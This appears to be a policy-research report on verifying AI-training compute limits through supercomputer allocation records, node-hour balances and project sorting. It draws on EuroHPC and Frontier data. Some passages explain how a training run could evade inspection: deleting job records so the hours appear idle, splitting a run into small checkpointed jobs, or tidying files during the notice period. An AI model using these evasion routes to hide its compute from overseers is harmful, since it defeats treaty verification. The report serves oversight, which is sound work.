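The principal investigator must submit a final report on a standard template within three months of the end of an award. Under EuroHPC JU's 2024 terms, the investigator also needs an employment contract that runs for at least three months beyond the award, so they should still be employed when the report is due. *EuroHPC Access*, a guide from IZUM, which operates Vega in Slovenia, mentions progress reports only for projects that want a continuation. Most one-year projects therefore report once, after all their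 jobs have finished.

These final reports may arrive too late for an annual declaration. One round of Regular Access awards runs from 15 February 2026 to 14 February 2027, with final reports due in the middle of May 2027. If a state declared its 2026 computing in March 2027, it would have the proposals and job records for these projects, but might not yet have any account from the investigators of what they had done. An INCITE project would have filed a year of quarterly reports by then.

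A team that never reports may lose the right to apply again, and the ban can extend to every member of the research group. The penalty could hurt a university department that depends on EuroHPC machines, but it comes too late to stop a running project and matters little to a group that already has what it wanted. Argonne suspends a team's jobs when its reports are late. A European program would have to collect reports during the award before it could do the same.

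Teams can lose computing time they don't use. Under LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), the operator cuts a project's allocation to 60 percent of its original size after six months, unless the team has already used more than 40 percent. For example, a team that had used 35,000 of its 100,000 node-hours would drop to a total of 60,000 and have 25,000 left for the second half of the year. The operator applies the rule to national and European projects alike and gives at least a month's notice. Other EuroHPC machines probably have a similar rule, since this one follows a decision by the Joint Undertaking.

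Anyone adding up awards has to subtract these cuts, as with INCITE's reassigned time. The rule covers only non-industrial projects in the Regular and Extreme Scale modes, so a company with a large AI award can leave it unused for months and then use it in one burst, which is roughly the pattern of a big training run. The reason may be innocent, but an inspector would want the dates of the jobs as well as the yearly total.

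### How many bodies share one machine

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking controls only part of the time on its machines. It puts the EU's share at 35 percent for the smaller, petascale systems and up to 50 percent for pre-exascale systems such as LUMI and Leonardo. The host country, or the consortium of countries that paid for the machine, allocates the rest.

A draft of EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022) sets out how time on Daedalus, a Greek machine, is divided, though the signed text may differ. The EU's share of the time is proportional to its share of the cost and cannot exceed 35 percent. The consortium members, Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro, agree among themselves how to divide the rest. If the machine delivered a million node-hours in a year, the Joint Undertaking could report what at most 350,000 of them were used for. Information about the other 650,000 or more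 would have to come from the four governments, two of them outside the EU, or from their research agencies.

The operator, the Greek public body GRNET, would supply the job records, so the declaration for one medium-sized machine could have up to six contributors. They might follow different rules. GRNET's *Progress Reports* sets a deadline of two months for production projects and one month for smaller ones on ARIS, Greece's existing national machine. If Greece kept those deadlines for its part of Daedalus, two teams whose projects ended on the same day could have reports due a month apart, to different offices and on different templates.

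A full declaration for LUMI would involve about a dozen bodies, because half of the machine's time goes to the Joint Undertaking and half to a consortium of eleven countries. Finland, where the machine stands, would presumably have to sign for projects that Polish or Belgian reviewers had chosen. It could report each project's node-hours from the operator's records, but it would depend on the other countries for the proposals.

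Leonardo may become more complicated still. Cineca (2026), the consortium that runs it, reports that an AI system with a budget of €430 million is due to join the machine. The European Commission, Italy's research ministry and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency are paying for it. A regional government, the national weather agency, a physics institute, two foundations and Cineca itself are also partners. If partners receive computing time in return, each may keep its own list of projects, and the cybersecurity agency may be reluctant to show its list to foreigners.

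Some of the EU's share is allocated outside the eight modes. The Governing Board can grant a small percentage without a call, for strategic European initiatives or emergencies, according to policy principles in slides from ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre. In October 2026 the board endorsed such time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed simulation of the planet. A separate competition, the AI Grand Challenge, gave four startups 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo (EuroHPC JU, 2025). An inspectorate that collected only the lists from the regular calls would miss both kinds of allocation.

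A team can also hold European and national time on the same machine. Particle physicists at the WLCG, the computing network that serves CERN's experiments, identified these as separate routes to most EuroHPC systems. Neither allocator would necessarily know the team's combined total, but the operator would if the team used the same names on both accounts.

Identifying the same person on different machines should become easier. Each EuroHPC machine has had its own procedures for logging in, allocating time and scheduling jobs, but in April 2026 the Joint Undertaking opened a common access point with a single method of identifying users, according to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026). If national programs adopted the same identities, an inspectorate could total one person's use across several countries.

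### What becomes public

The Joint Undertaking has given itself fairly broad rights to publish. Under the user terms for Vega, which IZUM hosts, it may release a user's name and organisation, the project's name and description, and the resources used. The 2024 AI call also allows it to publish the final report and the names of the whole team, starting one year after the award ends. Neither document requires it to publish any of this information.

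For the Regular round that ends in February 2027, the same one-year delay would mean that researchers outside government could not use final reports to check a declaration for 2026 before February 2028. An inspectorate could avoid this wait if the agreement entitled it to the reports as soon as the Joint Undertaking received them.

Published papers are another way to check a project. Users must acknowledge the Joint Undertaking in their publications and give the project's identification number, the machine, its site and its country. An inspector could search for that number and see whether a project declared as fluid dynamics had led to papers about fluid dynamics. A lack of papers would prove little, since good projects can fail and journals are slow to publish.

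Operators also publish statistics for whole machines. Cineca's yearly report covers both national and European use of its computers, and its *Annual Report* page has editions back to 2021–22. Such a report could help an inspectorate find national projects that the Joint Undertaking does not know about.

### Who audits the records

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examines the Joint Undertaking every year to give assurance about the accounts, as its work programme describes. In its latest report on the EU's joint undertakings, which covers 2024, the court gave a positive opinion on accounts, revenues and payments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). The Joint Undertaking's own annual activity reports have a similar focus. The edition from EuroHPC JU (2022) has sections on internal audit, conflicts of interest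 and error rates in spending, and EuroHPC JU's *Publications* lists the 2025 edition, released in June 2026.

A financial audit would probably not expose a language model trained under the title of a climate project, because the payments could all be in order, but it may help confirm the number of hours. In the draft for Daedalus, the EU reimburses operating costs according to the hours allocated to the Joint Undertaking. An operator that inflated those hours would overcharge the EU, and the Court of Auditors and the EU's anti-fraud office have the right to investigate.

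The draft *Hosting Agreement* requires much more record-keeping and reporting on computing time itself. The operator must keep traceable, auditable records of access and use. Every quarter it must report monthly figures for average job size and for the jobs that users submitted, completed and failed to complete, including the number for each principal investigator. By 31 March each year, it must give the Governing Board an audit report on the previous year's use of access time. It must keep the audit records online for at least 90 days and then offline, for the length of the agreement or as the Joint Undertaking requires.

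Some of these figures would need work before they could be used in a declaration. The draft counts core-hours (a core is one of the many processing units inside a node) and sorts jobs by queue and user without stating their purpose. Its detailed audit of users covers only the time the Joint Undertaking manages, which on Daedalus is about a third of the machine. The national shares would need an equivalent procedure.

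Still, an AI agreement could build on one provision in the draft. The Joint Undertaking can send its own staff or "any other outside body authorised to do so on its behalf" to carry out checks, and it can visit the site with seven days' notice. If the signed agreements kept that wording, the Joint Undertaking might be able to authorise an international inspectorate without renegotiating every contract. Lawyers would have to decide whether checking compliance with a treaty counts as checking the hosting agreement. The draft also requires inspectors to keep what they see confidential, and seven days' notice gives an operator time to clean up its files.

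### European and American records compared

| | United States (INCITE and ALCC) | Europe (EuroHPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the proposal | 15-page narrative and a milestone table with node-hours | About ten pages, with milestones and benchmark results |
| Reports from projects | Quarterly and final at Argonne | Usually one, within three months of the end |
| Publication | INCITE fact sheets with awarded node-hours | Right to publish use, and final reports after a year |
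| Share of the machine under one authority | Nearly all, under the Department of Energy | 35 to 50 percent, with the rest under national bodies |

The American proposal is the better starting point for a declaration because it has a milestone table. The difference is probably modest for large simulation projects, where European applicants also have to persuade scientists that their request is reasonable. It looks much larger for industrial AI, where a technical check lasting a few days gives little basis for judging an applicant's purpose.

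Reporting is the European programs' clearest weakness and the easiest to fix. The operators already produce quarterly statistics under the draft hosting terms, so the Joint Undertaking could ask investigators for a short progress report each quarter. It might limit this to awards above, say, 50,000 accelerated node-hours, to spare small teams the paperwork.

Europe's publication terms are stronger than INCITE's. INCITE publishes what a project was given, while the Joint Undertaking has the right to publish what a project used and how it described its results, though outsiders benefit only when the Joint Undertaking exercises that right.

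The division of a machine's time among several allocators is the hardest problem to fix, because it follows from who paid for the machine. The hosting entity should probably be responsible for the declaration, since its scheduler records every job, whichever country awarded the time. Each allocator would then supply the proposals and reports for its own projects, and the host would list any project whose documents had not arrived. Otherwise, one country's missing file could delay a LUMI declaration or cause it to leave out that country's node-hours.

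## Balancing a year of node-hours: Frontier in 2024

Frontier is much easier to account for than LUMI because a single facility runs it under a single government department and publishes figures each year from which an outsider can draw up a balance. The node-hours the machine could have delivered should equal the sum of those charged to projects in the allocation programs, those used by anyone else, and those in which nodes stood idle. The most recent assessment listed in OLCF's *Center Reports* covers 2024 and was published in April 2025. A 2025 edition should have followed in spring 2026, but neither Oak Ridge nor Argonne seems to have put one online.

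### From one job to a yearly total

The accounting system charges each job to the project's allocation according to the nodes it reserved, regardless of how heavily it used them. Oak Ridge has long charged this way. NCCS's *Job Accounting*, an archived page from the laboratory's National Center for Computational Sciences, explains that a job is charged for whatever it makes unavailable to others. OLCF's *Job Accounting on Commodity Clusters* gives the example of a job that reserves six 16-core nodes for an hour and is charged 96 core-hours, even if it uses only two cores on each node. Both pages describe older machines, but charging by the node-hour follows the same principle. This helps an inspectorate because a training run cannot use more node-hours than were reserved for it, so the charge sets an upper limit on the computing, even if the true amount was far lower.

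The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), another US government laboratory, has released anonymised job records from its Kestrel supercomputer, which uses a common scheduler called Slurm. According to NLR, the records include the resources each job requested and used, and an estimate of its energy consumption. To protect its users, the laboratory replaced other fields, including the job's name, the folder it ran in and the script that started it, with coded values.

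That script would help an inspector, since it normally names the program to run, but users can give a program any name they like. The energy estimate can't identify the program either, because a well-written fluid simulation also keeps the accelerators busy. So even these fuller records don't show what the nodes computed.

Oak Ridge keeps its accounts in the Resource Allocation Tracking System (RATS). *Employing a Software-Driven Approach to Scalable HPC System Management* (Barlow, 2025) describes how a researcher applies for a project through a website and an administrator reviews the application. RATS then sets up the project's accounts and storage, and gives the scheduler limits on the size and length of its jobs. Another part of the software gathers usage data, shows how fast each project is using its allocation and supports queries about individual jobs. Barlow says it also helps with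 auditing.

*High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the facility tracks node-hours by job and can total them by user, project, program and machine. These records would supply most of what a declaration of use needs. But the same system, RATS, both grants access to the machine and counts its use, so anyone who controls it could change the list of projects and the totals together. An inspectorate should therefore still ask for the scheduler's own records and add up the node-hours itself.

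Even honest accounts can omit some hours or count them in the wrong year. On the older clusters, OLCF calculated use once a day from the jobs that had finished the day before, so a job that ran from Tuesday into Wednesday appeared in Thursday's figures. The calculation left out any job without an end record, for example because the system had failed. If Frontier's accounts follow similar rules, the hours of a job cut off by a system failure look like idle time, and a job that runs past midnight on 31 December may be counted entirely in the new year. The year-end effect should be small, since a job that held all 9,856 nodes for the last twelve hours of December would move about 118,000 node-hours.

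The public can already do some of this addition for Argonne's machines. ALCF (2026) offers Aurora's job records from 1 January to 16 July 2026 and a dictionary that defines the fields. ALCF also posts files on the status of Aurora and Polaris, which should help separate idle time from outages.

### What the annual assessment measures

Each spring the Oak Ridge facility answers questions from the Department of Energy about the previous year, such as whether the machines met their targets and whether the facility divided the time among the programs as agreed. ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report* follows much the same plan and includes a reply to a recommendation about the previous year's report, which suggests that someone outside the facility reads these documents. But they are performance reports and were not designed to satisfy a suspicious foreign government.

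Three of the measures matter for a balance:

- Overall availability = (hours in the period − hours of outage) ÷ hours in the period
- Scheduled availability = (hours in the period − hours of outage) ÷ (hours in the period − hours of scheduled outage)
- Utilisation = node-hours used ÷ node-hours available

For Frontier in 2024, the three figures were 98.49, 99.81 and 86.66 percent. The year had 8,784 hours, so the machine was down for about 133 hours, about 116 of them scheduled. Abraham and colleagues also report an average of 665 hours between outages of any kind and 2,192 hours between unscheduled ones. By their formulas, these averages correspond to twelve outages, three of them unscheduled. An inspectorate could reasonably ask for the date and cause of each.

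It would have good reason to ask, because the balance excludes outages. The published figures cover node-hours "used outside of outage periods", and the hours available exclude outages too. If engineers ran something on the whole machine during those 133 hours, as they might to test a repair, the account would omit up to 1.3 million node-hours of computing.

An outsider can check the published figure for available node-hours by multiplying the number of nodes by the hours in the period and by the overall availability. Summit, Frontier's predecessor, had 4,608 nodes and ran from 24 January to 15 November 2024. The calculation gives 32,362,990 node-hours for Summit, and the published figure is 32,363,750. For Frontier's first nine months of full service, using the 9,408 nodes that OLCF counted in its assessment for 2023, the result is within 0.02 percent of the published 59,755,069.

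Frontier's published total for 2024 is 1.7 million node-hours less than the roughly 85.3 million that would have been available with 9,856 nodes all year, probably because the machine gained nodes during the year. A hardware description, OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, gives about 9,400 nodes in 74 cabinets, whereas Abraham and colleagues give 9,856 in 77. The published total fits almost exactly if the facility started the year with 9,408 nodes and put the other 448 into service in early June. An inspectorate would need the actual date, since 1.7 million node-hours is more than twice the average INCITE award on Frontier for 2026.

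### The balance

| | Node-hours | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 83,607,613 | 100% |
| Used by INCITE projects | 43,394,129 | 51.9% |
| Used by ALCC projects | 18,785,422 | 22.5% |
| Used by discretionary projects | 6,773,090 | 8.1% |
| Used outside the three programs | 3,500,582 | 4.2% |
| Idle | 11,154,390 | 13.3% |

Abraham and colleagues publish the first four figures in the table and a total of 72,453,223 node-hours used. The table's last two figures come from subtraction. The three programs together used 68,952,641 node-hours, so on these figures the residual is about 3.5 million node-hours that were used but not attributed to any program.

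Only the discretionary total can be checked project by project from the report. An appendix lists every discretionary project with its principal investigator, title, latest allocation and node-hours used. The Frontier rows add up to 6,773,098 node-hours, eight more than the printed total, almost certainly because of rounding. A declaration would need a similar list for INCITE and ALCC, whose public documents show what was awarded rather than what was used.

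The list also shows that a project's use can far exceed its latest allocation. The largest discretionary user in 2024 was an Oak Ridge project to build an AI foundation model for weather and climate, led by Aristeidis Tsaris. It used 1,900,161 node-hours, and its latest allocation was 20,000. A chemistry team led by Giuseppe Barca of the University of Melbourne, which won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for work on Frontier, used 806,701 node-hours and had the same latest allocation. Both projects may well have had larger allocations earlier, since the appendix gives only the most recent one. But an inspector who judged the size of discretionary projects by their listed allocations would have missed the AI project, which accounted for 28 percent of all discretionary use.

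Four projects account for 64 percent of the discretionary node-hours, and dozens of others used fewer than a hundred each. A small inspectorate could therefore check most of this program's node-hours by reviewing a few project files.

The report does not break down the residual of 3.5 million node-hours, which is equivalent to using the entire machine for about fifteen days. The facility counts jobs run by its staff and suppliers when it calculates utilisation, but the program totals cover only the three programs. Much of the residual is therefore probably testing and maintenance. Oak Ridge staff also worked on record-breaking benchmarks that year, including one on 9,604 nodes. Such runs are too short to explain the whole residual, because it would take more than 120 of them at three hours each to use that much time.

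The facility could probably explain the residual without much work. Abraham and colleagues refer to staff and vendor "projects", so these jobs should have project names in RATS like any others. The facility seems to have chosen not to publish the missing list.

Idle time is a much larger item, and a machine like Frontier can hardly avoid it. Jobs that requested at least a fifth of the nodes used 57.55 percent of the node-hours in 2024. To start such a job, the scheduler usually has to keep nodes empty until enough others are free. Polaris, a much smaller machine, had a utilisation of 94.7 percent in the same year, according to ALCF. At that rate, Frontier would have had about 4.4 million idle node-hours instead of 11.2 million. Summit's utilisation in its last year was 73.34 percent.

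Still, the idle figure could hide undeclared computing, because it is calculated by subtracting the recorded jobs from the time available. If somebody deleted the records of a training run, its node-hours would move from "used" to "idle" and the total would still add up. An inspector therefore needs something other than job records, such as electricity readings, to confirm that idle nodes were idle.

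### Converting node-hours into training runs

To compare these figures with the limits in treaty drafts, an inspectorate has to estimate how much training one node-hour could support. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each Frontier node has four MI250X accelerators. AMD rates each one at 383 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the node's peak speed is 4 × 383×10^12, or about 1.53×10^15 FLOP/s.
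2. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a node running at peak speed for an hour would do about 5.5×10^18 FLOP.
3. At a hardware utilisation of 30 percent, it would do about 1.65×10^18 FLOP.

Each MI250X consists of two dies that software treats as separate accelerators, so a programmer sees eight per node. The figure of 383 trillion is for both dies together, so multiplying it by eight in the first step would give twice the correct answer.

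The 30 percent is an assumption and the least certain number in the calculation. Large training runs fall well short of peak speed because the accelerators spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. A node-hour would provide 1.1×10^18 FLOP at 20 percent and 2.2×10^18 at 40 percent, the rate used earlier for Leonardo.

A benchmark gives a practical ceiling on the computation a node-hour can deliver. In 2024, Frontier reached 11.39×10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 4.2×10^18 FLOP per node-hour, on a test that solves equations in mixed precision, doing much of the work in the faster, less exact formats that AI training also uses. A real training run would be very unlikely to match this rate, because the test consists mostly of the matrix arithmetic that accelerators do best. An inspectorate that wanted to be sure of missing nothing could use the ceiling, but it would then have to investigate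 many innocent projects.

The table uses the 30 percent estimate and assumes that a run on the whole machine has all 9,856 nodes without interruption.

| Size of training run | Node-hours on Frontier | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, the lowest monitoring threshold in the drafts | 6,000 | 37 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP, the strictest prohibition | 600,000 | 2.6 days |
| 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act | 6 million | 26 days |
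| 2×10^26 FLOP, a rough estimate for the largest runs of 2026 | 121 million | 17 months |
| 10^27 FLOP, the loosest prohibition | 600 million | 7 years |

These durations are several times shorter than the earlier estimates for a machine running at 10^18 operations a second. The estimate for an ordinary project also changes. An average INCITE award of 740,000 node-hours could support a run of about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, slightly above the strictest limit.

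If all the computing that Frontier delivered in 2024 had gone to training, it would have amounted to about 1.2×10^26 FLOP, or about 60 percent of the estimate for one of this year's largest runs. The residual of 3.5 million node-hours alone is equivalent to about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which is nearly six times the limit in the strictest prohibition and somewhat more than the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B. The idle time is equivalent to 1.8×10^25 FLOP.

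A training run does not need all its node-hours at once, either. Developers save a model's state at intervals and can restart from the last saved copy, so a run could consist of hundreds of separate jobs, each within the scheduler's time limit. An inspector should therefore not dismiss the residual just because it is made up of small pieces. Most of the idle time would still be awkward to use this way, because gaps between large jobs can be short and the number of free nodes keeps changing.

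Baker and colleagues would set each check at half the strictest limit, so Frontier's accounts would need to balance to within about 300,000 node-hours, or 0.4 percent of the year's use. The residual in the published figures is 4.8 percent of use. The public totals are therefore not precise enough for this check, though the facility's internal records may well be.

### Thirteen months of INCITE

The residual of 3.5 million node-hours is probably too low, because the table of program use appears to include a month outside 2024. Under the facility's 13th month policy, INCITE projects that do not continue into the next year may keep running through January.

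The INCITE figure of 43,394,129 node-hours is 112 percent of the 38,755,000 that the facility allocated. Elsewhere in the report, Abraham and colleagues state that INCITE stood at 105.3 percent on 31 December 2024 and reached 112 percent by 31 January 2025. (The sentence about December refers to "INCITE 2023", which must be a slip, since OLCF had already given 107.9 percent for that year.) At 105.3 percent, INCITE projects would have used about 40.8 million node-hours by the end of 2024. The other 2.6 million were used in January 2025, but the total for the machine covers use only through December.

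Removing those hours from INCITE raises the residual from 3.5 million to about 6.1 million node-hours. But the previous year's projects had also run into January. According to OLCF, INCITE's 2023 projects had used 21,458,611 node-hours on Frontier by the end of that year and eventually reached 111 percent of their 19.9 million. So they used roughly 0.6 million in January 2024, and adding those hours to the 2024 account lowers the residual to about 5.5 million.

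Another table in the 2024 report supports this reading. It divides the time delivered on Frontier into 61.8 percent for INCITE, 28.1 percent for ALCC and 10.1 percent for discretionary projects. The corrected figures for the calendar year give the same shares to within a tenth of a percentage point, while the uncorrected figures give 62.9, 27.2 and 9.8 percent. One table appears to cover the calendar year, and the other appears to cover the 2024 INCITE projects for as long as they ran.

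The correction matters most near a threshold. If used for training, 3.5 million node-hours would supply 58 percent of a 10^25 FLOP run, and the corrected 5.5 million would supply about 90 percent. An inspector who stopped at 6.1 million would conclude that the residual could hide a complete run. Assuming a slightly higher utilisation would also push the corrected figure over the threshold.

It also changes the comparison with 2023, when Frontier delivered 51,587,492 node-hours and the programs accounted for 46,227,647, leaving a residual of about 5.4 million. With both years cut off in December, the residual hardly changed in 2024, though it fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent of use because the machine was in full service for longer. The published 2024 residual of 3.5 million suggests instead that unexplained use fell by a third. The discrepancy arises because the INCITE figure stopped in December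 in 2023 but ran past December in 2024, although similar footnotes in both years' tables describe it as covering "all" of that year's program. Anyone comparing annual declarations would have to check the cut-off date in each one.

None of this looks like concealment. The report gives the dates and percentages an outsider needs to find the problem, and the facility has a sensible reason to count the extra month, because it reports to the Department of Energy on how fully it delivered INCITE's allocation.

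### A total from the wrong year

The table for Summit has a more obvious mistake. It lists 21,359,812 node-hours for SummitPLUS, a special program for the machine's last year, and 178,290 for ALCC. Those add up to 21,538,102, but the printed total is 29,932,793, which is more than the 23,735,169 node-hours the whole machine delivered in 2024.

The wrong number is the total from the previous year. In its 2023 assessment, OLCF printed 29,932,793 at the foot of the same table, where it matches the rows above it. Somebody presumably updated the rows for 2024 but not the total. The percentages beside the rows, 99 and 1, fit the correct sum.

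Adding up the rows instead gives Summit a residual of about 2.2 million node-hours, or 9 percent of its use. An inspectorate that relied on the printed total would get a residual of minus 6.2 million and would at least notice the error. A stale total just below the hours delivered would be more dangerous, because the account would seem to balance and nobody would have an obvious reason to add up the rows.

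The report also has smaller errors, such as listing Summit's scheduled availability as 98.82 percent in the summary and 98.92 percent in the chapter on operations. Since honest records contain errors like these, an inspectorate should agree with the facility in advance on how to handle them. For example, the facility could have thirty days to correct an error and show the records behind the correction, and the inspectorate would keep both versions. The inspectorate could then distinguish ordinary carelessness from repeated errors that always reduced the residual.

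### What to ask the facility for

Filling most of the gaps in the 2024 account requires a specific record for each. The gap sizes below are estimates and should not be added together, because some overlap or describe the same hours in different ways.

| Gap | Node-hours | Equivalent training | Record to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside the three programs, corrected to the calendar year | 5.5 million | 9×10^24 FLOP | Every staff, vendor and other project, with its hours and purpose |
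| INCITE use in January 2025 | 2.6 million | 4×10^24 FLOP | Job records divided at midnight on 31 December |
| Growth of the machine | 1.7 million | 3×10^24 FLOP | Date on which each new cabinet entered service |
| Outages | Up to 1.3 million | 2×10^24 FLOP | Date and cause of each outage, and any tests run during it |
| Idle time | 11.2 million | 1.8×10^25 FLOP | Idle periods for each node, with electricity readings |

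The list of projects outside the programs should come first. Suppose it accounted for 5.3 million of the 5.5 million node-hours. The remaining 200,000 would amount to about 3.3×10^23 FLOP, which is below even the half-limit for the strictest draft. The inspectorate could then check whether the listed purposes were true. If the facility could explain only 4 million node-hours, the other 1.5 million would be enough for two runs at the strictest limit, and an inspector would want to see the individual jobs.

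Those job records should be easy to hand over. The public file for Aurora covers six and a half months and takes up only about 165 megabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the records show when named people worked and on what. The facility could replace each name with a code, as the National Laboratory of the Rockies did for Kestrel, as long as each person always had the same code. Inspectors could then total the year's node-hours for every user and project, and ask for a name only when a total needed explaining.

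## Deciding which declared projects are AI training

An inspectorate can learn from a balanced account how many node-hours each project used, but not which projects trained AI models. A project in a science program may still be AI training, because these programs invite it. INCITE's call for proposals invites AI campaigns and compute-intensive deep learning as well as simulations. Applicants have to show that they need such a large machine, and INCITE (2026) lists "data and AI at scale" among the needs that qualify. AI proposals may also go to a separate data and AI panel.

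Argonne's AI for Science program helps teams reach that scale. According to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026), it supports large-scale training, gives each project staff collaborators and a postdoctoral researcher, and prepares teams to apply to INCITE or ALCC. On Frontier, the largest discretionary project of 2024 was already building an AI model of weather and climate. At 30 percent hardware utilisation, its 1.9 million node-hours could have supported about 3×10^24 FLOP of training, three times the strictest draft limit.

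### The Summit survey

*Learning to Scale the Summit* (Joubert, Messer and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a test of sorting projects using allocation records. It counted how many projects on the Summit supercomputer used AI. The count covered 662 project-years, with a project counted once for each year it ran, and more than half (352) were discretionary.

They relied mainly on the proposals. INCITE and ALCC proposals each had about ten pages of narrative, but discretionary proposals were usually about a page long. When they were unsure after reading a proposal, they sometimes read the project's publications or asked the facility's liaison.

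They put each project into one of three classes for each year. "Active" meant that the team used AI that year. "Inactive" covered past use, planned or possible use, and use in a closely linked companion project. "None" meant that the proposal showed no serious interest in AI. To count as a user, a team had to have chosen AI deliberately and said so. This excluded, for example, a team that didn't know its mathematical library had been tuned by machine learning.

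About a third of the surveyed projects were active AI users, and another 8 percent were inactive users. In INCITE, the active share rose from 20 percent in 2019 to about 31 percent by the time of the survey, when another 28 percent were inactive. Joubert and colleagues describe AI use in ALCC as significant, especially in 2019–20, and found many AI users among the discretionary projects. Their charts show shares of projects rather than node-hours, so an inspectorate can't use the survey to work out how much of the machine's computing time went to AI.

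They called their list of ways to use AI tentative and their sorting of projects "inherently somewhat approximate", and they had to leave some projects' use undetermined. They published no error rate, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have chosen a different class.

The survey's "active" category is also too broad for an AI agreement, because it includes teams that ran somebody else's finished model as well as teams that trained their own. Most projects used AI as one component of a larger calculation, but a few trained at very large scale. One team used 4,600 Summit nodes to train a network that reconstructs electron density from microscope images, and reached a peak of 2.15×10^18 operations a second. A run that held that speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six days.

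The applicants also had no reason to hide their use of AI, and some probably hoped that mentioning it would help their proposals. Under a treaty that restricted training, a team breaking the rules would leave it out of its proposal. The survey therefore shows that knowledgeable staff can roughly sort honest proposals, but it provides little evidence of whether they could sort dishonest ones.

### Newer counts

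In *Aurora*, Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) list the programming tools that early projects used on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. The list includes AI frameworks, which are software packages for building and training neural networks, for 10 of the 34 INCITE projects in Aurora's first year and 3 of the 13 ALCC projects. The INCITE share, 29 percent, is close to the active share on Summit.

A list of software is a poor way to sort individual projects, though. One of the ten INCITE projects generates certified random numbers with a quantum computer, and its only listed tool is an AI framework. A drug-discovery project with "deep learning" in its title has no AI framework listed. Amanda Randles's blood-flow simulations have only AI frameworks listed, but the project's 2026 fact sheet contains no mention of AI. The list could be wrong or the fact sheet incomplete, and an inspector would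 have to ask which.

Nine of the 75 fact sheets that INCITE published for 2026 describe plans to train a foundation model or language model. These nine projects hold 2.6 million node-hours on Frontier, about 7 percent of INCITE's time there, and 6.35 million on Aurora, about 22 percent. Some of those hours will go to simulations that produce training data, so these shares are upper limits on the time the nine projects will spend on training. The count leaves out teams that plan to train smaller models, such as neural networks that predict the forces between atoms.

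Titles alone would mislead an inspector. "System level view at the disease with atomic resolution" sounds like a simulation, but its summary describes training protein models on Frontier. "AI-Controlled Adaptive Modeling of Subsurface Geothermal Systems" is mainly a simulation of water flowing through hot rock, although AI adjusts the simulation as it runs.

### A sorting rule

An inspectorate could sort projects in three steps:

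1. Convert the project's whole budget into FLOP, as if the team spent all of it on training. If the result is below half the agreed limit, the project is **below the limit by budget alone**.
2. If the budget is larger, read the proposal and milestone table for any work that changes a model's parameters. If there is none, the project has **no declared training**.
3. If there is some, the project **needs inspection**.

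Checking the budget comes first because it doesn't require trusting the applicant. A team with too few node-hours to exceed the limit can't exceed it, whatever it runs, provided it stays within its budget and has no other source of computing time. Accepting that a project involves no training still means trusting the applicant, so inspectors would have to check a sample of jobs from projects that declare none.

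If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, half of it is about 300,000 node-hours on Frontier at 30 percent utilisation. A team would need about 60 percent utilisation to reach the full limit in the same number of node-hours, which is unlikely on so large a machine. The same cut-off can serve as a first approximation for Aurora, because its nodes are slightly faster than Frontier's in the mixed-precision benchmark. Allen and colleagues report 11.64×10^18 FLOP/s on 9,500 Aurora nodes, or about 4.4×10^18 FLOP per node-hour. Training may run faster or slower than this comparison suggests, so an inspectorate should replace the estimate with measured rates when it has them.

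Under the strictest draft, only five of the 75 INCITE projects would fall below the cut-off and pass the budget test, if a node-hour on Polaris counts the same as one on the larger machines. An average Frontier award could support a run above that draft's full limit. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the cut-off rises to about 3 million node-hours and 74 of the 75 projects pass. The inspectorate's workload therefore depends far more on the treaty's limit than on how well inspectors read proposals.

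Budgets would settle more cases in other programs. NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California, initially gives AI projects up to 10,000 node-hours on its Perlmutter machine, or 40,000 GPU-hours, since each node has four A100 chips. These initial awards are far below half the strictest limit, which is about 1.1 million GPU-hours at the 40 percent utilisation used earlier for Leonardo's A100s.

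On Leonardo, EuroHPC's Playground, Fast Lane and AI for Science awards would all pass too, since the largest of them is 360,000 GPU-hours. Only the bigger Large Scale awards to companies would need inspection. Machines with faster chips, such as JUPITER, would need a lower GPU-hour cut-off.

### Sorting six awards

A rule of thumb gives the approximate size of model these budgets could train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of computing often use about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of operations is then about 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion parameters.

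The table applies this to six 2026 INCITE awards, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It leaves out the smaller allocations that two of the projects have on Polaris.

| Project | Node-hours on Frontier and Aurora | Possible training (FLOP) | Largest model (parameters) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear structure (Hagen) | 2.2 million | 3.6×10^24 | 170 billion | No declared training |
| Catalysts (Alexandrova) | 150,000 | 2.5×10^23 | 45 billion | Below the limit by budget alone |
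| Riboswitches (Piquemal) | 1.3 million | 2.1×10^24 | 130 billion | Needs inspection |
| Clinical records (Crivelli) | 800,000 | 1.3×10^24 | 100 billion | Needs inspection |
| Biological networks (Jacobson) | 750,000 | 1.2×10^24 | 100 billion | Needs inspection |
| AuroraGPT (Stevens) | 3 million | 5.0×10^24 | 200 billion | Needs inspection |

Gaute Hagen's project simulates atomic nuclei, and its summary mentions no AI. Its million node-hours on Frontier would be enough to train a model with about 117 billion parameters. Nothing suggests that the team will do this, but the size of its allocation doesn't rule it out.

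Anastassia Alexandrova's team plans to train some models to replace chemical calculations that take a lot of computing time. An inspectorate could still leave the project alone because the whole award is too small to matter.

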